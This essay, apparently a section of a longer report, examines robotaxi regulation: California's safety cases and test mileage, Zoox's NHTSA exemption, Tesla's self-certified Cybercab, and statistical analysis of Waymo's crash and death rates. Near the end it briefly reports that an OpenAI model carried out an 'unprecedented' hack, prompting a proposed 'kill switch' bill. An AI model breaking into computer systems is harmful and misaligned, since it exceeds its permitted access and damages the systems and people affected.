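A robotaxi company may need permission from both a state and the federal government. A state can ask whether the software drives well enough to carry the public. The federal standards, set by NHTSA, cover the vehicle's equipment and are an obstacle mainly when a company leaves out the steering wheel and pedals. Waymo's current cars have these controls, so the company has mainly had to satisfy the states. Zoox left them out and asked NHTSA for an exemption. Tesla also left them out of its Cybercab, but declared that the car met the standards.

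### California's stages and the safety case

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to offer a public service. The state's DMV requires 50,000 miles in each test phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The company starts with a broad claim, such as "these cars can carry passengers in San Francisco without unreasonable risk", and divides it into narrower claims until it can test each one. One of these might be that a car will not make anyone's injuries worse after a collision. The company would list the ways a car could worsen injuries, explain how the car handles each one, and point to the test results.

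This makes gaps easier to find. Someone reading such an argument for Cruise's cars could have asked what happens if the injured person is under the car. Someone looking only at total mileage would have had no reason to ask that. The *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, lists 34 questions for regulators. One is whether the company has shown that the car "will not endanger or injure anyone by its near-term post-collision actions".

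A safety case covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a software update like the one behind Waymo's school bus violations can make it wrong. The California DMV therefore expects companies to keep revising their safety cases as long as the system is in use.

Companies will have to give the DMV a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, including how the evidence supports it, but they won't have to submit all the evidence, which the department said could be "highly technical and voluminous". The department also declined to prescribe a single engineering standard, because several recognised approaches exist. Both decisions are understandable, but they leave the DMV relying on the applicant's summary of its own work. The Center for Auto Safety's checklist includes whether qualified independent auditors have passed the safety case. Requiring such an audit would be useful, because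 auditors could examine the evidence that the department doesn't receive.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours, while a company with ten test cars might take several months. That distance is enough to expose common faults. Cruise's cars needed remote help every four to five miles in late 2023. At that rate, a company's cars would need help more than 10,000 times in a 50,000-mile test phase.

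A 50,000-mile phase will probably miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million miles, the chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles is about 5%. If the cars complete the phase without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, which a typical American driver covers in 14 months.

Waymo's school bus problem falls between these extremes. In the autumn of 2025, its fleet of about 200 cars in Austin was illegally passing stopped school buses a total of 1.5 times a week. If each car drove 1,300 miles a week, that was about one violation every 170,000 miles. A 50,000-mile test phase under the same conditions would have had roughly a one in four chance of including at least one violation. Cruise had driven more than five million miles, over 100 times the distance required for one phase, before its car dragged the pedestrian.

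The driverless phase tests whether the car's fallback and the remote staff can cope when nobody on board can take over, which the first phase can't test. But the 50,000 miles serve mainly to reject cars that are plainly not ready. Evidence about rare dangers has to come from the safety case, simulations and staged tests.

### Zoox asked for an exemption

Zoox initially certified that its vehicle met the federal standards, as Tesla would later do. NHTSA investigated, inspected two of the vehicles and told Zoox in December 2024 that it had found several apparent violations. In June 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA granted it that August, on the condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the standards. The exemption also barred Zoox from selling the vehicles and restricted paid rides.

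To run a commercial service, Zoox needed a second kind of exemption, called Part 555 after the section of the regulations that governs it. A company petitions NHTSA, which publishes the petition, takes public comments and then publishes its decision with reasons. NHTSA (2026) published Zoox's petition on March 11 and took comments until April 10. It granted a two-year exemption on July 31.

Zoox has an exemption from parts of eight vehicle standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility, lamps and windshield wipers. To grant it, NHTSA (2026) had to find that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The suppliers' association MEMA (2026) noted in its comments that an exemption must also be consistent with the public interest and the aims of vehicle safety.

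Such a test could favour Zoox, because a wiper helps a human driver see the road and Zoox's vehicle has no human driver. The R Street Institute, a think tank, made this argument about steering wheels, pedals and mirrors as well. However, showing that a vehicle doesn't need wipers doesn't show that its software can drive. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately".

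NHTSA deals with the driving through conditions on the exemption. It issues "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as Zoox's technology matures. Carrier Management and the law firm Baker Donelson, in Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describe the main conditions:

- Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, and they must be in the United States.
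- The vehicles may not operate in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and hand over data and video after incidents.
- It may not sell the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA can change the conditions, or withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. The exemption's reporting rules are stricter than those in the federal order that covers the rest of the industry. They include precursors such as traffic violations and inappropriate stops. In May, the agency had refused to require every robotaxi company to report these. An exemption gives NHTSA leverage because Zoox has to accept the conditions to get it.

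TTD, a federation of transport unions, had urged NHTSA to be wary of approving the petition because of the precedent it would set. A few weeks before the approval, Zoox recalled its software over how its vehicles dealt with heavy smoke, a problem mentioned in TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA evidently did not consider the fault a reason to refuse.

### Tesla certified the Cybercab itself

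On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs. It had told NHTSA that they met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Tesla certified its own car, as every carmaker does (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The dispute is over whether it can do so for a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

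Tesla argues that the Cybercab already complies and so needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026) reports Tesla's position as that the rules on manual controls don't apply to the car. Tesla has a commercial reason to take this view, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build Cybercabs by the millions and an exemption would limit production to a few thousand.

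The argument has some basis. Zoox pointed out, while seeking its first exemption, that NHTSA had previously recognised that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required. Zoox suggested that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation of the rules, but understood the agency to require an exemption.

The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to get around. It requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA is rewriting its rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, which would hardly be necessary if they didn't apply to driverless cars. NHTSA says "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes, so Tesla probably has the weaker case, at least on the brake pedal.

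On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. One was whether the company had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers observed that if Tesla did this and then removed them, it might have broken the separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla marked its entire answer confidential, as it once did with the narratives of its robotaxi crashes. As of November 6, the public knew nothing about Tesla's reasoning beyond its general position, and NHTSA had not announced a decision.

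NHTSA could accept Tesla's answers and close the investigation, or it could seek a recall or civil penalties, according to Gear Live (2026). ntv's *US-Behörde knöpft sich Teslas Robotaxis vor* (2026), a German news report, warned of heavy fines. The federal maximum in 2025 was $27,874 per violation, and the law counts each car as a separate violation, so 1,000 Cybercabs could cost Tesla about $28 million. A recall would be worse for Tesla because it couldn't fix the lack of a brake pedal with a software update. It would have to install controls, stop using the cars or persuade NHTSA that the violation didn't affect safety.

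Tesla could also apply for an exemption after all. On the day NHTSA approved Zoox's vehicles, it announced a rule allowing exemptions for vehicles that a company has already built (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Under an exemption, Tesla would have to accept a production limit and probably conditions like Zoox's.

The missing brake pedal is probably not a serious danger in itself, because a Cybercab passenger with no steering wheel could do little with one. It matters more that Tesla's choice let it avoid the monthly reports, the weather restrictions and the limit on numbers. The investigation is examining whether Tesla was allowed to skip that process, and it will not establish how well the Cybercab drives. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop a standard for driving performance.

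### What Texas requires

Texas requires much less proof than California. Under Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the state's motor vehicle department to run driverless cars commercially. It gets this largely by stating in writing that its cars can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition, and that they are insured and comply with federal law. It also has to give the authorities a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The state doesn't require a set number of test miles or a safety case.

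Texas can suspend or restrict an authorization if the cars endanger the public, so like NHTSA it relies mostly on acting after problems appear. The Cybercab investigation also matters to the state, because if NHTSA decides that the car doesn't comply with federal law, Tesla's statement to Texas that it does will have been wrong. Gear Live reported in September that state records showed 45 Cybercabs among Tesla's 420 registered autonomous vehicles.

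### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

People who want proof before deployment point out that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part in a test. The company also knows far more about its cars than anyone else, so it makes sense to require it to show that they are safe. The Center for Auto Safety adds that carmakers have a history of neglecting safety when no firm rule binds them.

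However, if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, every month spent on paperwork leaves people driving trips that robotaxis could have driven more safely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument when it asked NHTSA to decide quickly on Zoox's petition and give full weight to the benefits of automated vehicles.

The number of lives at stake depends on the size of the fleet. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. A new company with 100 robotaxis, each driving 1,300 miles a week, would cover nearly seven million miles in a year. Even if its cars were involved in half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, delaying them for a year would mean about 0.04 more deaths.

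But a delay at the start may also push back everything that follows. Suppose robotaxis eventually drive a tenth of all American miles and halve the death rate on those miles. They would save about 2,000 lives a year, so reaching that point a year later would mean about 2,000 more deaths. This is a serious argument against a process that takes years and produces no new information.

It is a weaker argument against testing. The calculation assumes that the new cars are safer, which the tests are meant to check, and a good record at Waymo is little evidence that Tesla's or Zoox's software is safe. A year of testing also may not delay the industry by a year, since companies need time to build cars and depots anyway. Deploying too early can also cause delays. Cruise lost its California permits after one crash and never again carried passengers without a driver.

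### How a small fleet limits the harm

Letting a company start with a few cars and add more as the evidence accumulates can provide some of the benefit of both positions. The suppliers' association MEMA defended exemptions on similar grounds, arguing that controlled exemptions let companies validate new technology in the real world.

Suppose the software has an unknown fault that seriously injures someone once every five million miles. The company learns of it from the first injury and takes six months to fix it, about as long as Waymo seems to have needed for its school bus problem. Meanwhile, the cars stay on the road, each driving 1,300 miles a week.

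| Cars in the fleet | Average wait for the first injury | Further injuries before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 months | 0.7 |
| 2,500 | 11 days | 17 |
| 5,000 | 5 days | 34 |
| 20,000 | 1 or 2 days | 135 |

On average, the first injury happens after the same number of miles whatever the size of the fleet. The cap on fleet size limits the injuries after that, because a fleet 200 times larger drives about 200 times as many miles while engineers fix the fault. A company can ground its cars as soon as it learns of the fault, but Cruise and Waymo both chose not to.

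The table also shows that a small fleet finds rare faults slowly. If a regulator limited a company to 100 cars for ten weeks, the trial would have less than a one in four chance of exposing this fault. It would be better to raise the limit after a set number of miles without serious problems than on a set date.

Zoox's exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 over two years. That is more than the 4,000 cars Waymo had in October 2026 after years of public service. The cap alone would therefore do little to protect the public from a fault in Zoox's software. The Operational Authorizations could do more if NHTSA uses them to hold the fleet well below the cap until Zoox has a track record.

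A national cap also doesn't stop a company from putting all its cars in one place. About 800 Waymos were enough to block streets all over San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025. California can cap a fleet in part of a company's territory, which is more useful than a national cap when the danger is that many cars will stop together.

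## Crash rates, and how many incidents occur before a regulator acts

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that has driven enough miles and published enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a meaningful crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death.

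The table covers every crash, regardless of fault. For the first three rows, Waymo publishes differences, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Air bag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury crash at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
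| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash, front of one car to rear of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The difference between three serious crashes and 58 is far too large to be due to chance. Because three is a small number, the exact reduction is uncertain, but it is very likely at least 85%.

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. That makes sense, because careful drivers can avoid hitting other cars but have less influence over whether other cars hit them.

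### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's staff describe the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. They start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where the cars operate. They then limit the data to passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is therefore no worse than these drivers, though comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

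The next adjustment is for location, because dense city streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This matters because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The last adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would show 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy air bags, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

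Waymo counts a crash involving one of its cars only if something touched the car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is fair, but it leaves out crashes that a car helps cause without being touched. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people complained of back pain. Waymo doesn't count this crash, both because nothing touched its car and because it happened on a freeway.

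Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which somebody was hurt or an air bag opened. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest, another road user hit it from another direction. Waymo's recurring mistake was stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. This was the opposite of the Cruise car's mistake, which was to move when it should have stayed put. The review relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, but its findings are consistent with the table above.

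### What outsiders found

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The three researchers read the federal reports on automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. At least two of the three had to agree. They discarded 78% of the crashes as too trivial. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers had not reported.

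That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo claims. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but that is too few to draw a conclusion from.

The study's judgments are independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. The study also counts other companies' crashes, but it calculates a crash rate only for Waymo because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo's mileage was available.

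In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 76% fewer. The IIHS benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's is about 4.6 even before it adds unreported crashes. The main reason for the gap is probably that IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Adjusting the IIHS rate for unreported crashes and comparing it with Waymo's current record gives a reduction of about 64%. Waymo's method seems better for a taxi that works downtown, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

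Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police reports. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers across 25 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to one of Waymo's critics, quotes an observer who wished more of the analysis came from outside the company but noted that "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS has now done some of that independent analysis, and its results mostly support Waymo's claims about injuries.

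### The deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo:

- **San Francisco, January 19, 2025.** A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. A 27-year-old man died, and police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability.
- **Tempe, September 14, 2025.** An empty Waymo slowed to turn into a parking lot and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the next lane, according to Waymo's federal report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Less than a second later a car ran over him and drove off, a company spokesperson said in an account carried by Boing Boing (2025).
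- **Dallas, August 7, 2026.** A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Another driver played a large part in all three crashes. The Waymo in San Francisco could not have prevented its crash. In Tempe, it matters how sharply the car slowed, and the public account of that comes from Waymo. The Dallas crash resembles the Cruise crash of 2023 because a collision with another car sent a pedestrian into the robotaxi, and it raises the same question of whether the software reacted to the first impact.

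The first two deaths occurred during Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The third occurred after the June cut-off, in a city outside the five areas. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, presumably including the first two, so its figures can include at most one more fatal crash, unless Waymo could not get the police report.

### What 271 million miles can prove about deaths

At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in an average of about 3.3 deaths. But rare events occur irregularly, so a fleet of average drivers might have one death or six over that distance.

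The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, and we expect λ of them, the chance of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For zero events, the formula simplifies to e^(−λ). With λ = 3.3, average drivers would have a 4% chance of covering the distance without a death.

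So even a record with no deaths would have been only moderate evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than average. The rule of three gives the same result faster. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, if a fleet drives N miles with no deaths, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/N. For Waymo, that upper limit would have been 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely under the national rate.

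With two deaths, Waymo's rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, and the 95% range is about 0.1 to 2.7. That range extends from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than double it. Average drivers would have two deaths or fewer over the same distance more than a third of the time.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument influential in 2016, when it concluded that proving an automated car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). The distance depends on what the company wants to prove. Showing that cars cause 10% fewer deaths takes roughly 30 billion miles, because chance variation can easily hide such a small difference. Koopman estimates that about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison, which seems right if the cars are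 much safer. Average drivers would have 24 deaths over that distance. If Waymo had 12, the top of its 95% confidence interval would be 21, still below 24. With its planned fleet of 20,000 cars, Waymo could reach 2 billion miles in 2028.

Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its safety research director, Trent Victor, told Zipper so.

When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided that mileage by the two deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. As the two-car example showed, this comparison is unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once and spreads it over the miles of every vehicle, while Raifman counted a whole death against Waymo even though its car was one of several that the Tesla hit. His result has also reversed.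 Waymo has since more than doubled its mileage, apparently without another death in the five areas, and the same calculation now gives it a better rate than the average.

A fairer comparison counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo should have been in about six fatal crashes by June, but it is known to have been in two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This favours Waymo, but the human drivers used faster roads, where crashes are deadlier. If that lowers the expected number from six to four, the chance of two or fewer rises to 24%.

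Indirect evidence also comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Robotaxis don't drink or text, and it would be odd if a 95% cut in serious injuries came with no cut in deaths. So Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers on the streets they use now. But that inference is based on the kinds of crashes human drivers have, and is little help in judging the risk from a rare software fault that no human would share.

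### Objections to the average

**Waymo's cars have mostly driven on slower roads.** Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with human drivers is "not apples to apples" because its cars have mostly used streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, which partly answers his objection. Yet in the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location probably corrects for some of that difference, but not all of it. None of Waymo's figures apply to freeways, where California stopped its cars in November.

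Robotaxis in California carry nobody for about half their miles, so Koopman would expect a third as much harm to occupants as in an ordinary taxi, even with equally good driving. This biases the injury figures, but only to a limited extent. Empty seats don't reduce injuries to pedestrians. Air bags also open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%.

**Average drivers are the wrong benchmark.** They include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would want a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo says the public data for one don't exist. A report by Impact NYC attempted this comparison for New York and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, dismisses this as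 wrong. Waymo's serious-crash rate is uncertain in any case, because it has had so few serious crashes that one or two more, or a looser definition of "serious", would change the rate a lot.

Waymo keeps changing its software, and its total pools the miles driven by every version since 2020. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update and count miles from zero again. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, that recent versions have driven most of the miles, and that it tests each release before using it.

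Both sides are right, one about injuries and the other about deaths. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so it drove about 51 million in the next three months. Average drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo at its usual rate would have had 34. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the increase would be visible in one quarter of data. A quarter is far too short to detect a change in deaths, because average drivers would have had only 0.6. Waymo could therefore publish injury rates for each major release without losing much.

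**Citywide death counts prove very little about robotaxi safety.** Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that city streets have not become safer. San Francisco had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. (It also reports a 2.6% rise in San Francisco's injuries, but its own numbers, 2,896 and 2,907, work out to 0.4%.) Waymo drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024. Human drivers would have had about 0.5 fatal crashes over that distance, so even a flawless fleet of that size could not visibly change the city's total.

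Zipper's related worry, which is more serious in the long run, is that pleasant, convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car. A Waymo with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce injury crashes. But a robotaxi ride only adds risk if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed home.

**A good average can hide a repeated fault.** This objection matters most to a regulator. Suppose a software fault seriously injures someone once every 20 million miles. Over Waymo's mileage to date, it would have injured about 14 people. The fleet's rate of serious crashes would be more than five times what it is now but still about 70% below the human benchmark, so anyone who looked only at that comparison would think the fleet was very safe.

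The school bus violations did not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident for years. He concedes that this isn't optimal "on a purely utilitarian basis", but he thinks society will demand it. A better reason to judge individual incidents is that, as in the school bus dispute, a low average crash rate is a reason to keep the cars on the road but not to leave a known fault unrepaired.

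### A formula for incidents before intervention

How often a fault recurs before anyone stops it depends on three quantities:

incidents = rate per mile × fleet miles per day × days until action

If a fault causes an incident once every 2 million miles, a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day will have one every four days on average. If 40 days pass before the company or a regulator acts, there will be about 10 incidents. A fleet twice the size would have about 20 in the same period. The Poisson distribution applies here too, so when 10 incidents are expected, the actual number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17.

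The example is realistic, since Waymo drove about 560,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. If it had 20,000 cars, each driving as far as its cars do today, it would cover about 3.7 million miles a day, and the same fault would cause 74 incidents in 40 days. To keep the number at 10, someone would have to act within six days.

Reporting rules account for some of those days. Minor crashes go into a monthly report, so NHTSA may not hear of one for about 45 days. In the example, 11 more incidents would occur during that delay, compared with one or two under a five-day deadline.

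The formula treats the delay as fixed, but regulators often wait for a certain number of incidents, and a larger fleet reaches that number sooner. We can allow for this by splitting the total:

incidents = (incidents the regulator waits for ÷ share that become known) + (rate per mile × miles per day × days to act after that)

Suppose a fleet has one incident every four days, the regulator learns of only one in four, and it takes 20 days to act after learning of the third. Twelve incidents will occur before the regulator learns of three, and five more before it acts, for a total of 17. Doubling the fleet would raise the total only to 22, because only the number of incidents during the 20 days would double. In this case, better reporting would help more than a faster decision. If the regulator learned of every incident, the total would fall to eight, while acting immediately after the third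 report would reduce it only to 12.

School bus violations suggest how large a share of incidents may go unseen. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin were illegally passing stopped school buses about once every 170,000 miles. The whole fleet was driving about 3.3 million miles a week, according to Understanding AI. At Austin's rate, the fleet would have illegally passed about 19 buses a week nationally, while Austin's cameras caught one or two a week. Other cities may have had fewer buses or better luck, so the national figure is only a rough guess, but Waymo could have checked it against its own recordings.

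A company can also reduce the miles driven on faulty software by giving new versions to a tenth of its cars first. The fault in the example would then cause an average of one incident in 40 days instead of 10 incidents. But there is a 37% chance that the company would see no incidents in that time and send the faulty version to all its cars.

### How long it took in practice

The real cases follow no consistent threshold. The table counts days from the first incident that became public.

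| Case | Action | Known incidents | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | California suspends driverless permits | 1 | 22 |
| Waymo passing school buses, 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 1 | 25 |
| The same | Waymo decides on a recall | At least 20 | 71 |
| Waymo hitting a child, 2026 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 1 | 5 |
| Waymo in freeway work zones, 2026 | California bars it from freeways | At least 16 | 214 |

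The recall row combines the Atlanta incident with the 19 or more in Austin that Reuters reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In the freeway case, Waymo itself had withdrawn the cars for part of the 214 days.

A regulator can open an investigation quickly, but doing so doesn't change how the cars drive. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the child's injury in Santa Monica after one crash. In May 2024, it was investigating 22 Waymo incidents at once, including collisions with gates and parked vehicles and reports of driving on the wrong side of the road, according to TechYes' *Waymo nhtsa investigation crash wrong side road*. Waymo's recall over gates and chains came a year later. The formula measures the time until somebody repairs or restricts the cars, so the dates of the investigations are little help in estimating how many incidents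 the public was exposed to.

A single incident can justify intervention, even though it provides almost no information about the crash rate. Cruise reported more than five million driverless miles before its car dragged the pedestrian, and one such event in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million. But the regulator also had a recording of what the car did, and the rest of the fleet ran the same software.

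The formula leaves out the harm that acting early can cause. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If so, grounding the whole fleet for 40 days would lead to about five more of these crashes, assuming that human drivers replaced every mile. In the worked example, grounding would prevent 10 incidents, so it would reduce serious injuries only if more than half of those incidents would have seriously hurt someone. Incidents in which a car drags a person meet that threshold, but those in which a car passes a stopped school bus almost certainly don't. Even if Waymo's estimate is five times too high, the threshold is still one in ten.

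A regulator that can restrict the cars only where the fault occurs can reasonably act after one or two precursor incidents, without waiting for an injury. Keeping Waymos away from school buses at pick-up times, or off freeways, gives up a small part of the benefit and prevents nearly all of the incidents.

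## What carries over from robotaxis to other AI systems

Self-driving cars were on public roads years before chatbots became popular, so people who argue about AI policy often cite them as a precedent. Some think the cars show that AI companies need outside limits, while others think exaggerated fears delayed cars that would have saved lives.

### Cummings's five lessons

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argued for outside limits in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote it in 2023 and drew five lessons:

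1. Human error moves from driving to programming. A coding mistake can stay hidden for a long time, which makes it harder to deal with than a driver's mistake.
2. Nobody can predict all the ways in which AI will fail. Her example was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason.
3. Estimating probabilities is different from using judgment. In June 2022, a Cruise car turning left guessed that an oncoming car would also turn, although it was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the other car hit it.
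4. AI needs maintenance. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus because its software had assumed the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the correct lidar reading.
5. AI affects the whole system around it. About 20 Cruise cars once lost their connection to the remote centre and trapped another driver in the jam.

The fifth lesson has held up best. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a much larger version of the jam she described. Her second lesson also looks right, since nobody seems to have foreseen that a rule about clearing the way for buses would send Waymos past children.

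Her fourth lesson is right that an AI system goes out of date without maintenance, but updates can also introduce faults. Waymo's school bus fault came with a software update. A regulator therefore has to check updates as well as look for neglected maintenance.

Cummings was too pessimistic about software errors. She doubted that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers because software is so error-prone. Waymo's cars now have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to both the company and the insurers' institute. Its programmers' mistakes have caused far fewer injuries than the drivers' mistakes they replaced. Cummings also reported that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Waymo's cars now have about half as many rear-end collisions that injure someone.

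Her comments on language models have held up least well. She wrote that they may give you "nonsense", while a self-driving car can kill you. Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) that members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" law in July 2026 after an "unprecedented" hack by an OpenAI model. A model that can break into computer systems can do more than produce nonsense. But the hack strengthens her conclusion that AI needs limits, because she reached it even though she thought language models were fairly harmless.

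Cummings opposed a ban or even a pause. She wanted agencies to define where and how an AI system may operate, issue permits on that basis, and hire people who understand the technology. California's robotaxi rules of April 2026 largely follow her first two recommendations. The rules worked reasonably well in November, when the state took Waymo off freeways before anyone got hurt.

### Did fear cost lives?

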